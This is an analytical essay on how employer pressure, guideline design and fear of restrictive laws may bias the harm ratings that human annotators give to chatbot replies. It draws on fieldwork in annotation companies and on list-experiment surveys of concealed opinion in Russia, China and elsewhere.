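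Guidelines can make very fine distinctions. Futurism describes a set, uncovered by the magazine Inc., from Surge AI, a labelling company whose contractors help train chatbots. Under these rules, last updated in July 2024, a chatbot should refuse to write an essay about gay people all pushing a "gay agenda", but may answer a request for a good joke about gay people. A contractor who finds both requests offensive, or neither, still has to treat them differently.

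For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 annotators in India, 10 people who managed annotation work in several countries and 12 practitioners who used the labelled data. New annotators usually had two weeks of general training, then a few days on each project's guidelines, though companies sometimes skipped the project training when a deadline was close. Most of these annotators labelled images for self-driving cars. Rating harm takes more judgment, but a vendor can organise the work in much the same way.

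Once the work begins, the project can mix in test items whose answers it already knows. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) put four into every batch of 2,500 tweets and returned the whole batch if an annotator failed to identify them. The project decides which answers are correct, so a rater who sincerely disagrees with them fails just as a careless one does.

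Some projects also compare raters with each other and drop those who disagree too often. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI's researchers filtered workers by agreement in 2022, while Anthropic's researchers chose not to in a project that year.

Reviewers then correct the labels. At the Indian companies that Wang and colleagues studied, a quality analyst checked every label, a senior analyst checked a sample and a project manager made a final check, by which point accuracy was usually around 98%. The client therefore receives a mixture of raters' answers and reviewers' corrections. *RE-AD* (2026) describes a newer system in which language models check annotators' work against the client's requirements during labelling, as an alternative to punishing mistakes afterwards. The system only gives advice on subjective questions, but if a project keeps only the final label,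 there will be no record of what the rater first thought.

Raters can lose pay or their jobs for making errors. GIZ reports that companies often demand 98 to 99% accuracy and that workers who fall short may lose their jobs or have to work extra hours. Suppose a rater labels 250 items a day and has to reach 98%, which allows her five errors. If ten of the items are about religion and she answers all ten against the guidelines, her accuracy falls to 96% even if her other 240 answers are correct.

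### Fieldwork inside annotation companies

In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang studied how this system affects the people in it. They spent several weeks at two companies, in Buenos Aires in June 2019 and in Sofia in July 2019. Their 24 interviews also included managers at annotation companies in Iraq, Kenya and India, and staff at a Berlin company that used labelled images. The Buenos Aires office employed about 200 people, mostly from poor neighbourhoods, at the minimum wage of $1.70 an hour. The Sofia company relied on about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East.

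When the researchers asked what "quality" meant, people at both companies said, in different ways, that it meant doing what the client expects. Annotators took their doubts to a reviewer, who could pass them to a team leader, the quality department and finally the client. One reviewer in Buenos Aires had been certain of her interpretation on an earlier project, but when the client rejected it, she decided she had been wrong all along.

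In Sofia, annotators sorted photographs of faces by sex, age group and seven ethnic categories that the client had listed in an email. Miceli and colleagues thought the categories were hard to apply, but the annotators called the task easy and obvious. Limited English may have made some of their answers sound simpler than they were, but the researchers concluded that annotators mostly saw the categories as self-evident rather than imposed by the client. If the same happens with safety guidelines, a rater who has used them for months may no longer notice where the client's idea of harm differs from her own, and could sincerely say that she always gives her honest opinion.

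Leaving out the rules doesn't guarantee independent opinions either. In one trial project, a potential client asked the Buenos Aires team to invent its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station, but the team tried to guess which categories the client would value most. Safety raters with vague instructions might also try to guess what an American AI company considers harmful.

Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied two annotation centres in India between June and August 2022. They observed the work for 160 hours, talked with annotators and team leads on the office floor, and held nine in-depth interviews with senior team leads and managers. Whenever a checker changed a label, the centre recorded an error against the person who chose it. Annotators received a performance score from 1 to 4, which included their error rates and a "goodwill" score based partly on how compliant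 they were.

One annotator there could not tell whether a product was a film or a video game. A colleague advised her to skip it because a drop in accuracy would lead to a meeting and a lecture. A skip like this would look like self-censorship in a dataset, but the topic was harmless and she was worried about her employer. A project that finds many skipped or "unsure" answers on political items should therefore compare them with equally confusing items on safe topics before attributing them to fear of the law.

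Annotators at these centres also turned their screens towards their neighbours to ask for advice. This probably improved the labels, but it would also let colleagues see what a rater thought about a sensitive item.

Disagreeing openly with the guidelines may achieve little. One annotator told Wang and colleagues that a client had rejected work for not separating dry grass from gravel, which the original instructions hadn't mentioned. He pointed out that the distinction didn't matter to a self-driving car when a fence stood in the way, but the company dismissed this as laziness. A safety rater who expected the same reaction might apply a definition of harm she thought was wrong without saying so.

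### Recent reports from Kenya and elsewhere

These studies took place before chatbot rating became a large industry, and none dealt with fear of the state. More recent reports describe similar pressure from employers. GIZ drew on interviews, consultations covering Africa, Southeast Asia and South Asia, and earlier research, including a 2025 report by the labour rights group Equidem. GIZ describes bonuses that make up 50 to 70% of some workers' total pay and that they lose if their performance falls too low. In the Philippines, companies sometimes penalise a whole team when one member misses a target. A rater there may worry about what her colleagues will think of an unusual answer even if her own bonus is safe.

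AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) draws on a confidential survey and direct contact with workers, who said that automated scores affected their bonuses, shifts and contract renewals. Some had spent months "on the bench", suspended without pay but still on call.

One of the moderators, whom the article calls Aman, came from Tigray in northern Ethiopia. During the war there, he had to judge large amounts of material about the conflict, much of it ambiguous. He said the ambiguity hurt moderators' scores and bonuses. He also said such material could make moderators fear for their own and their families' safety, especially when it concerned their communities.

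Aman's account comes closer than anything else in these reports to the problem of frightened raters. It is one person's testimony, and he did not say that fear had changed his decisions. But it shows that a moderator can feel pressure from an employer's scoring system and from a conflict at the same time. Any table of national laws would leave out the pressure from the conflict, because a moderator in Nairobi may be less worried about Kenyan law than about people in the place his family comes from.

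Non-disclosure agreements can make such fears harder to deal with. Participants in the African consultation told GIZ that managers often read these agreements as banning even informal conversations about distress. A rater frightened by an item may feel unable to ask a friend or a lawyer whether the danger is real.

She may also not know which company would defend her. When content moderators in Kenya sued Meta and its contractor Sama, both companies at first disputed the court's jurisdiction, according to GIZ's *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026). Kenya's High Court rejected that argument. The lawsuit was about working conditions, but a rater who had followed it might doubt that a foreign client would help her if a rating led to trouble with the police.

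### Asking for an opinion and asking for a rule

The meaning of a rating depends partly on what the rater was asked to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views so that the data records how people differ. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one definition, whether or not they agree with it. Röttger and colleagues argue that a project should choose one approach deliberately, because otherwise its data will neither record the range of opinion properly nor reflect one standard consistently.

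They tested the difference by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and giving every group the same 200 Twitter posts. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group got the prescriptive question and a short definition, but no further guidelines.

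The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of raters, and P_e is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In the descriptive group P was 0.739, but P_e was about 0.67, so kappa was only 0.20. P_e is high when raters use one label much more often than the other, because they will often agree by accident.

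| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines made a large difference, but a short definition had almost no effect. The control group also disagreed about much the same posts as the descriptive group, which suggests its members relied on their own opinions. A safety project that gives raters a one-line definition of harm may therefore be collecting opinions, even if its question sounds like a request to apply a rule.

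The choice of question also changes what counts as a false answer. Suppose 100 raters see a reply that clearly breaks none of the client's rules, and 15 of them press "Yes, harmful". If the question was about their own views, all 15 may be sincere. If it was whether the reply broke a rule, the correct number is zero, whatever the raters believe. The 15 must have misread the rule, let their own views override it, or been afraid to press "No", but the result doesn't show which.

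Raters may also feel safer answering a question about a rule than one about their own views. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes a 2022 DeepMind project in which researchers asked annotators whether a chatbot had broken specific rules, such as one against offering financial advice. A rater who says that a reply about religion breaks no such rule reveals less about her own beliefs than one who says she finds it harmless. This plausibly makes raters more candid, but nobody seems to have tested it on raters in a restrictive jurisdiction.

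### Twelve teams and one platform's definition

Tonneau and colleagues applied the rule-based approach across countries in their hate speech study. They recruited 36 annotators in twelve teams of three. Eight teams covered languages such as Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish, and the other four covered English-language tweets from the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya. Pay ranged from $5 to $24 an hour, depending on country, education and experience.

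The annotators labelled 540,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, using the definition of hate speech in Twitter's policy of September 2022. That policy protected people from attacks based on characteristics such as religion, gender and sexual orientation. A tweet attacking gay people therefore counted as hateful in both the Kenyan and American samples, regardless of the annotators' own views or local law on homosexuality.

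Agreement was moderate, with an overall kappa of 0.50. It ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish, and was 0.64 for the United States team. These figures are weak evidence about fear, because three people can agree when they share a rule, an opinion or a worry.

The study's first author reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful, and corrected the label where necessary. Suppose two of the three annotators are afraid to call a tweet abusing gay people hateful. The reviewer can correct the result if the third applies the policy, but he never sees the tweet if all three call it merely offensive. The test items offer some protection, but only two of the four in each batch were examples of hate speech.

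This procedure would catch one frightened annotator more reliably than a frightened team. It would also catch tweets wrongly labelled "hateful" more reliably than tweets that should have had that label but didn't. There is no evidence that fear affected this study, and the annotators did not necessarily live in the countries whose tweets they read. Other projects often use similar checks. Those projects could reduce the problem by also reviewing a random sample of items that nobody flagged.

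### When the employer and the state want different answers

The employer is a social referent, as the state is. A rater's beliefs about her employer can easily meet all four of Blair and colleagues' conditions, and those beliefs are often correct. Punishment by the state may be only a remote possibility, but its consequences would be much worse.

A simple calculation shows how she might weigh the two. Let c be the chance, as she sees it, that a checker will catch an answer that goes against the guidelines, and C the cost to her if that happens. Let s be the chance that an answer will get her into trouble with the authorities, and S the cost of that. If she has no strong view of her own, she will follow the client when

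c × C > s × S

Suppose a rater must say whether an item is harmful. The client's answer is "No", the safe answer under local law is "Yes", and the numbers here are invented. A "Yes" has a 50% chance of being caught and would lose her 20 units in bonuses, an expected loss of 10. A "No" has a one in 1,000 chance of causing legal trouble equivalent to losing 5,000 units, an expected loss of 5, so she presses "No". If the vendor then saves money by checking only one answer in ten, the expected loss from pressing "Yes" falls to 2, and she switches. The share of "harmful" ratings rises although neither her opinion nor the law has changed.

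Real raters are unlikely to calculate like this, and many will care about answering honestly. The example still suggests that projects should record how heavily they checked each batch.

It also treats the employer as one person, when the rater may be dealing with a foreign client and a local supervisor. The supervisor lives under the same laws as the rater and may share her fear. If the rater wrongly marks a reply as harmful, the supervisor can correct it only by answering "No" under her own name, and she might prefer to leave it alone. Her review would then not remove the effect of fear, and could even hide it by giving the label a second person's approval.

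Sometimes the client's guidelines and fear of the law lead to the same rating. China's labelling standards require companies to write rules that cover political offences, so a rater there who marks criticism of the state as unsafe satisfies both her employer and the authorities. Researchers cannot tell from the rating alone which of them she had in mind.

### One item and three explanations

Kenyan law punishes gay sex. A rater there might press "Yes, harmful" when a chatbot gives kind advice to a young man who says he is gay.

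She may be following a foreign client's guidelines, even though an American or European client would probably want "No". Suppose the guidelines tell raters to flag any reply that encourages illegal activity, without saying whose law applies. She knows that gay sex is illegal in Kenya, so she flags the reply. She isn't afraid and may not even disapprove. The client has accidentally brought Kenyan law into its own definition of harm, and it could fix this by rewriting the rule.

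Local law may instead have led her to hide her view, for fear of seeming gay, even though she knows the client would accept "No". Rewriting the rule may help a little by giving her a reason to press "No". It won't help much if she thinks her supervisor will suspect she is gay anyway.

Or she may be giving her own view, that homosexuality is wrong and the chatbot should have discouraged the young man. Her answer is what the project wanted if it asked for her opinion, but an honest error if it asked her to apply a rule that permits the chatbot's advice.

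One way to separate these explanations is to ask raters which rule they used. Most annotation projects don't record this, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out. It proposes that annotators report the relevant guidelines along with each label. For the Kenyan rater, naming the rule on illegal activity would reveal its ambiguous wording. But a frightened rater could cite the same rule to hide that fear.

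The table lists other signs, inferred from the studies above and from the theory of sensitivity bias. Nobody appears to have tested them on safety raters.

| What the project observes | If she is following the guidelines | If she is afraid | If it is her own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client makes clear that such advice is acceptable | She soon changes to "No" | She may keep pressing "Yes", or start skipping such items | She changes only if she accepts that her opinion is not what counts |
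| The rater explains her answer | She points to a rule that fits | She gives a vague reason or none | She gives moral or religious reasons |
| Police make a widely reported arrest | Little changes | "Yes", "unsure" and skipped answers increase | Little changes at first |
| The vendor checks fewer answers | She may take less care with the rules | She moves towards the safe answer | She moves towards her own opinion |
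| Kenyans living abroad rate the same item | They give the same answer under the same rule | They press "Yes" less often | They answer similarly, unless emigrants hold different views |

No single sign is conclusive. A devout rater may give no reasons because she is in a hurry, and a frightened one may give religious reasons because they sound respectable. Several signs supporting the same explanation would be more convincing, especially if they appeared on sensitive items but not on equally difficult ones, such as those about medical advice. The first row is probably the easiest to use because clients revise their guidelines anyway, but the project would need to keep old versions and record which one applied to each rating.

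### The case for strict guidelines

Detailed guidelines are worth using even though employers already put a lot of pressure on raters. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues shows that such guidelines can make labels far more consistent, which a developer needs if a model is to follow one policy. Guidelines also put the client's definition of harm in writing, so other people can examine and challenge it. Many workers like them too, and several told Miceli and colleagues that clear instructions made their work easier.

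A strict rule also gives a frightened rater an excuse. If a supervisor asks why she called a joke about the president harmless, she can reply that the client's rule permits jokes about politicians. The supervisor can then infer little about her politics from her answer. In Blair and colleagues' terms, the supervisor can still see the answer but has less reason to punish her for it. This should make her more willing to give a risky answer, although the evidence for that is theoretical.

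The excuse works best when the rule clearly covers the item, but Röttger and colleagues note that guidelines always leave gaps that raters must fill with their own judgment. Borderline jokes and unusual religious questions are likely to fall into those gaps. An official may also not care that a foreign company approved of the answer, and may even think the approval makes things worse.

Strict guidelines are also the wrong way to find out what people in different countries believe. If every team correctly applies the same American definition, their ratings will look alike even if their opinions are far apart. Researchers who want those opinions have to ask for them and accept that raters will have less protection when they answer.

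Finally, a rater can use the excuse only if she is allowed to mention the rule. Many clients treat their guidelines as confidential, and a non-disclosure agreement may stop her from showing them to a relative, a lawyer or the police. A client that wants candid answers on sensitive items could give each rater a short written statement that she applies the company's rules and that her ratings are not her own opinions. It could also explicitly allow her to show the statement to anyone who asks.

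## How much people misreport under authoritarian rule

Without direct measurements of safety raters, a project has to use opinion surveys from authoritarian countries to infer how often raters might misreport. In these surveys, researchers have compared answers to direct questions with estimates from methods that give respondents more privacy. The gaps range from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points, but the methods themselves may have produced part of the larger gaps.

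### How a list experiment works

*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey of about 1,600 people in Russia in January 2015. When asked directly, 86% said they supported Vladimir Putin's activities as president. The researchers also ran a list experiment to find out whether some of them were pretending.

Respondents were randomly assigned one of two lists. The first named three party leaders: Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov. The second added Putin. Respondents said how many of the politicians on their list they generally supported, but not which ones.

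The first group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the second 1.92. Because chance alone decided who saw which list, the two groups should have liked the three party leaders about equally. The difference must then come from Putin:

share supporting Putin = 1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81

The list put Putin's support at 81%, five points below the direct answer. The gap is only a rough estimate of sensitivity bias, since the margin of error on the list figure ran from 70% to 91%. A second list, with Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin in place of the party leaders, gave 79%. The results in March were similar, and the researchers concluded that most of Putin's support was sincere.

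The method hides a person's opinion only if her number could mean several things. Someone whose list includes Putin and who answers "none" reveals that she doesn't support him. An opponent of Putin who also dislikes the other three might answer "one" to be safe, which would make Putin look more popular than he is. Researchers call this a floor effect. Frye and colleagues worried about it because Russian politicians are generally unpopular, but found little evidence that it had changed their results much.

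### When a harmless name produces the same gap

A list experiment can also give a wrong estimate when nobody is afraid. People tend to undercount as a list gets longer, perhaps because they lose track or stop reading carefully. If adding a fourth name makes respondents overlook a tenth of a name on average, the estimate falls by ten percentage points even if everyone answers honestly. In a study of support for a dictator, this artificial deflation looks just like hidden opposition.

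A placebo list, which is a list experiment on a harmless topic, can detect undercounting. In 2015 the researchers asked Russians about foreign leaders and used Fidel Castro as the extra name. When asked directly, 60% said they supported Castro, but the list estimate was nine points lower, even though Russians had no obvious reason to lie about him. The gap for Putin was no larger, so undercounting could explain all of it.

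The researchers repeated the work between November 2020 and June 2022, a period that included the arrest of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In the surveys before the invasion, list estimates of Putin's support were 9 to 23 points below the direct answers. The gaps for harmless figures had also grown, so these results alone don't show that many more Russians had begun to hide their opposition.

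| Name added to the list | Date | Direct question | List | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | January 2015 | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| Castro | 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Putin | June 2021 | 69% | 46% and 48% (two lists) | 23 and 21 |
| Leonid Brezhnev | June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Pavel Grudinin, a Communist Party candidate | June 2021 | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Navalny | March 2021 | 22% | 23% | −1 |
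| Putin | June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Castro | June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

Subtracting the placebo gap from the gap for Putin gives a rough correction. This leaves a bias of about 1 point in June 2021, with Brezhnev as the placebo, and 7 points in June 2022, with Castro. The June 2022 estimate has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly 20.

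In June 2022 the researchers also tried lists of statements instead of names. Respondents counted how many statements applied to them, such as "I am satisfied with my income level", and some lists also included a statement of support for Putin. The gap was even larger, at 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro.

Frye and colleagues think that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some falsification. If the gaps reflected fear, Russians would have to be afraid to answer honestly about Castro, Brezhnev and Grudinin but not about Navalny, whom the state had just jailed. They think the simpler explanation is that the lists undercount support. If the lists also undercounted Navalny's support, he was more popular than either method suggests, so Russians may have been hiding support for an opponent of the government even if few were falsely claiming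 to support Putin.

The researchers switched from paper to tablets between the two periods, and the polling company took over the random assignment, but the researchers found no sign that either change had caused the problem. They recommend placebo lists for every such study. The usual statistical check is not enough, because their own lists showed little sign of other design faults and only the placebos showed how large the undercounting was.

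### The Chinese results

Surveys in China report some of the highest levels of support for any government. An early list experiment, part of the World Values Survey's face-to-face interviews there in 2012–13, found almost no exaggeration of that support. Later researchers criticised it because other people could check whether some of the harmless statements were true, such as one about attending a weekly sports match. Interviewers have also reported that people sometimes count the items on their fingers, which reveals which statements they agree with.

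Online surveys have found much more misreporting. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran four online list experiments in China using common measures of support for the government. People overstated their support by 16 to 22 percentage points when asked directly. In the version published the following year, the figure for confidence in the national government was about 25 points. The respondents were younger, richer and more urban than the Chinese population, so the figures may not apply to the whole country. Commercial raters who work online may be more like these respondents than like the general public.

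A survey of 1,602 internet users compared several topics. It ran from April to June 2018, just after China removed the limit on presidential terms, and its results were weighted to match the country's adult internet users. The table shows these results beside figures from 2012–13 and from another pair of online surveys in 2020.

| Survey | Opinion | Direct question | List | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
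| 2012–13, face to face | Trusts the central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| 2018, online | Trusts the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| 2018, online | Trusts the local government | 72.3% | 67.0% | 5.3 |
| 2018, online | Supports removing the term limit | 59.6% | 37.0% | 22.6 |
| June 2020, online | Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% | 24–29 |
| June 2020, online | Thinks China's system of government is best | 86% | just over 50% | about 35 |

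In the 2018 survey, the same people answered questions about all three topics, and the gap was four times as large for the term limit as for local government. Applying one bias figure to every political item from China would therefore miss much of the variation.

The question about the term limit also had a neutral option, and the 59.6% leaves out people who chose it. Only 44% of them supported the change when they answered through the list, so most apparently didn't support it. The same could be true of a rater who presses "Unsure" on a sensitive item, though some neutral respondents may have had no opinion.

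Fear was probably only one reason people exaggerated. The researchers measured self-monitoring, or how much people adjust their behaviour to make a good impression. High scorers overstated their trust in the central government more than low scorers did, which suggests that people praise it partly out of politeness. For the term limit, self-monitoring made no clear difference, and the researchers thought fear mattered more.

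The surveys in June and November 2020 each recruited about 2,000 people, with quotas for age, gender, income and province. When asked directly, around 90% again expressed support. USC Dornsife, the University of Southern California college where two of the researchers work, puts support for the Communist Party at between 50% and 70% when people answered through lists. The published article gives the average gap between direct and list answers as 28.5 points in one place and 25.5 in another, while the college's summary gives 28.5 as the maximum.

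Reported fear of protesting differed in the opposite direction, with the list experiments giving a higher figure than the direct question. Among people who said they wouldn't protest against the government, only 8% gave fear as the reason when asked directly. In the list experiments, nearly 40% of all respondents agreed that they wouldn't protest because they were afraid. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the direct question made people choose between fear and support for the government's policies, and a person can have both reasons. Undercounting in the list experiments can't explain the increase, because it would have lowered the list figure.

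The researchers think true support may be even lower, because people who worry about online surveillance may not trust a list either.

### Whether the Chinese lists overstate the gap

Neither the 2018 survey nor the 2020 surveys appear to have included a placebo list; the summary of Robinson and Tannenberg's paper mentions none. The Russian results make this a serious weakness. The 2020 surveys used lists of statements, such as "I love being close to nature", and in Russia that format produced a 31-point gap for Castro, which is at least as large as the average Chinese gap.

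Careless answers could also explain why support fell and fear rose. Frye and colleagues mention a model in which random answers push every list estimate towards 50%. Someone who picks a number at random will choose 1.5 on average from a list of three (0, 1, 2 or 3) and 2 from a list of four. The difference is 0.5, whatever the person believes. If a share e of respondents answers this way and the rest are honest, the estimate becomes

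list estimate = (1 − e) × π* + 0.5 × e

where π* is the true share who hold the view. Suppose half the respondents answer at random. If 94% truly support Xi, the list will report 72%. If 8% are afraid to protest, it will report 29%. These figures are fairly close to the Chinese results, although nobody in the example has lied.

To test for carelessness, the researchers asked respondents directly about three harmless matters, such as whether they enjoyed hiking, and later put the same matters in a list. By this measure, about half the respondents were careless, but removing them left the main results much the same. That is good evidence that random answering isn't the whole explanation. The test doesn't replace a placebo list, because it can't show whether an attentive person undercounts when the list gets longer.

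The Chinese studies might also understate the true gaps. Frye and colleagues cite an online study in Russia in which the list overstated support for Putin, an error called artificial inflation. Chinese online surveys may have the same fault, but it is hard to tell without placebo lists. Several teams found substantial concealment in China using different questions and samples, so it is still more likely than not, but their figures are best treated as loose estimates.

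The studies also differ on who conceals most. Robinson and Tannenberg found more self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger people, and the 2018 survey also found more exaggeration among people with high incomes. In the 2020 surveys, income and urban life made little consistent difference, but ethnicity did. In June 2020, Han respondents were about 5 points less likely than minority respondents to say directly that they supported Xi, but the list experiment put Han support about 20 points higher than minority support. If that estimate is accurate, the direct question reversed the order of the two groups.

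A rating project might see a similar reversal if raters from a minority have more to fear than their colleagues. Robinson and Tannenberg likewise warn that comparisons of support for governments across countries may be biased if people falsify more under some regimes than others. People also exaggerate their support outside closed autocracies. Kasuya and Miwa (2023), in *Pretending to support*, found social desirability bias in reported support for the Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte, who had won a competitive election.

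### The average across many studies

The general figure of under 10 points comes from a meta-analysis by Blair and colleagues, which combined 264 list experiments from 92 papers. For authoritarian countries, they separated studies where the expected bias was overstating support for the government from those where it was understating opposition. They did the same for some kinds of prejudice. A positive number means people reported the view more often when asked directly.

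| Topic and expected error | Average bias | 95% interval for the average | Middle half of predicted biases | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes, overstated | +14 | +7 to +21 | +5 to +24 | 21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes, understated | −8 | −16 to 0 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
| Religious prejudice, understated | −1 | −7 to +4 | −5 to +2 | 12 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation, understated | −1 | −8 to +6 | −8 to +6 | 16 |
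| Positive views on sexual orientation, overstated | −2 | −19 to +14 | −12 to +8 | 5 |

The fourth column is more useful than the average for predicting what a new study might find. It suggests an even chance that the bias in stated support for a regime would fall between 5 and 24 points, with a 95% range of −14 to +42.

The paper's summary table is the best place to check these figures. *Errata*, a note of corrections to the paper, lists several places where the text disagrees with the table. For example, one sentence gives the average for understated prejudice about sexual orientation as +2, but the correct figure is −1. The corrections don't change the paper's conclusions.

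Artificial deflation would affect the first two rows in opposite ways. If lists undercount, they make people seem to exaggerate their support for a regime more than they do, and they make hidden opposition look smaller than it is. If the true bias were the same size in both cases, the averages of 14 and 8 would fit a true bias of 11 points and an undercount of 3. There is no reason to think the biases are equal, but the example shows that deflation could account for part of the difference without removing the bias.

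The averages also depend on which studies researchers chose to run and publish. Blair and colleagues looked hard for unpublished work but knew they had missed some, including failed experiments. Their search ended in 2017, before the main Chinese online studies and the discovery of large placebo gaps in Russia.

### Religion and sexuality

The studies that found near-zero average misreporting of prejudice tested whether people hide hostility, which a respondent might do in a country where open prejudice is embarrassing. In a country that punishes gay sex or insults to religion, a rater has more reason to hide tolerance, so those averages are not evidence that raters there will answer honestly about religion and gay life.

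The article lists the countries behind these averages only in its supplementary materials. Its discussion of prejudice draws mainly on the United States. Researchers who want to use the averages for Egypt or Kenya should first check whether any of the studies took place in a country with similar laws.

An average near zero can also hide large biases. In *Measuring the Sources of Taste-Based Discrimination Using List Experiments*, Listo, Muñoz and Sansone (2025) surveyed a large, nationally representative sample in Chile about gay people at work. They used double list experiments, in which everyone answers two lists, one of which includes the sensitive statement. They found that people understated their discomfort with gay individuals by 15 to 23 points, which suggests that Chileans who disapprove know their disapproval is unwelcome.

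Groups within one country may also hide opposite views. Researchers in Argentina raised this possibility when they studied attitudes to same-sex marriage five years after it became legal. If people in liberal circles overstate their support and people in conservative circles understate it, the list experiment and the direct question may give similar estimates even though many people have given false answers.

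In countries where expressing tolerance is risky, most of the evidence comes from direct questions. Afrobarometer reports that in 2015, 96–97% of Ugandans said they would be uncomfortable with a co-worker, supervisor or fellow member of their religious community who was in a same-sex relationship. Uganda ranked last for tolerance of people in same-sex relationships among 37 African countries surveyed in 2021 and 2022. Majorities in Cabo Verde, South Africa, the Seychelles, Mauritius and Mozambique said they would like or wouldn't mind having gay neighbours.

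These figures don't show how many Ugandans privately feel comfortable. Tolerant people have good reason to give interviewers the majority's answer, especially since Uganda passed a harsh new law against homosexuality in 2023. But even if 20 points of the 96% were false, 76% would still be uncomfortable, so legal exposure could exaggerate a majority that would exist without it.

No published list experiment appears to measure hidden tolerance of gay people in a country that criminalises gay sex, or hidden acceptance of leaving a religion in a country that punishes it. This is probably the largest gap in the survey evidence for a project with raters in restrictive jurisdictions, because harm datasets contain many items on both subjects. Recent list experiments on feelings about Muslims and LGBT+ people took place in the Netherlands, Germany, Britain and the United States.

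### Counting the people who don't answer

List experiments need their own survey, but most existing surveys already record who declined to answer. Two political scientists built a rough index of self-censorship from item nonresponse in the World Values Survey. Item nonresponse means answering "don't know" or giving no answer to a particular question.

They chose three questions that might feel risky under an authoritarian government, about confidence in the government, human rights and democracy. They compared these with three harmless ones, about trust in other people, satisfaction with life and confidence in television. For a survey of n people with m questions of each kind, the index is

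index = Σ r_ij / (m × n) − Σ r_ik / (m × n)

where r is 1 if a person gave no answer and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers every person i and every risky question j, and the second covers the same people and every harmless question k. Subtracting the harmless questions is meant to remove people who often have no opinion or find surveys difficult.

In an invented example, 1,000 people leave blank 240 of their 3,000 answers to the risky questions and 90 of their 3,000 answers to the harmless ones. The blank rates are 8% and 3%, so the index is 0.05.

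The index averaged 0.022 in authoritarian countries and 0.014 in full democracies, a difference of less than one percentage point. A few countries account for most of that difference. China's scores in the 2001, 2007 and 2012 surveys were among the highest, and Morocco, Egypt, Jordan and Pakistan also had high scores in some years. Singapore, Thailand, Kuwait and Zimbabwe had scores similar to those of democracies. Authoritarian countries that elected their leader scored about 2 to 4 points lower than those that didn't.

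The researchers took this as a reason to doubt that people under authoritarian rule commonly pretend to like their governments. They reasoned that if the questions frightened people, more would have refused to answer. They also found no reliable link between the index and the Political Terror Scale, a five-point rating of state repression.

The lack of a link between misreporting and repression is weaker evidence than it seems. The harshest governments rarely allow such surveys, and North Korea, for instance, was not in the data. Repression scores also depend on what outsiders can see. Titova, Canen and colleagues argue in *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) that visible repression can fall while total repression rises, because a government may start hiding what it does. People who expect punishment may also stay quiet, so the state has nobody to punish. In the paper's estimates for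 Russia, visible repression increased between 2020 and 2025, but total repression was close to its maximum throughout. A country can therefore score low on a terror scale and still have many frightened citizens.

The researchers who ran the 2020 Chinese surveys also raised a more basic objection. Answering "don't know" isn't anonymous, because the respondent still gives that answer to an interviewer or a website. If she knows which answer the government wants, she may find it safer to give it than to refuse. The index would then miss the most frightened people, because they answer every question.

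Younger people in China might conceal their views mainly by giving the safe answer, while older people more often say they don't know. Among Chinese people born in the late 1980s and early 1990s, nonresponse was about as low as in Western democracies, but Robinson and Tannenberg found that younger people exaggerated their support more. These findings come from different surveys in different years, so the comparison is loose.

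A high index is therefore a reasonable warning sign, as in China, where list experiments also suggest concealment, but a low index is weak evidence of honesty. Similarly, if few people in a rating project press "Unsure", that is weak evidence that they are rating honestly.

### A plausible range for harm ratings

A rating project can't assume that its bias will match the bias found in surveys, because the potential bias grows with the share of people who hold the risky opinion. In most surveys in authoritarian countries, a majority supports the government even when measured by list experiments, so only a minority has anything to hide. In harm ratings, the risky opinion may be the more common one, so the potential bias could be larger.

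It therefore helps to estimate what share of the people with a risky opinion concealed it. For overstated support, that share is the gap divided by the list estimate of the share who don't support the government. The figures below are not corrected for artificial deflation.

| Survey | Don't hold the safe view | Gap in points | Implied share who conceal this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, January 2015: support for Putin | 19% | 5 | 26% |
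| China, 2018: trust in local government | 33% | 5.3 | 16% |
| China, 2018: removal of the term limit | 63% | 22.6 | 36% |
| China, 2018: trust in central government | 23.3% | 13.7 | 59% |

Suppose 80 of 100 raters privately find a joke about the president harmless. If 16% of those 80 conceal this by pressing "Yes, harmful", the bias is 13 points. If 59% do, it is 47 points. On an item where only 20 raters hold the risky view, the same rates give biases of 3 and 12 points. In the earlier invented examples, a quarter of raters switched, which is between the 16% and 59% rates used here.

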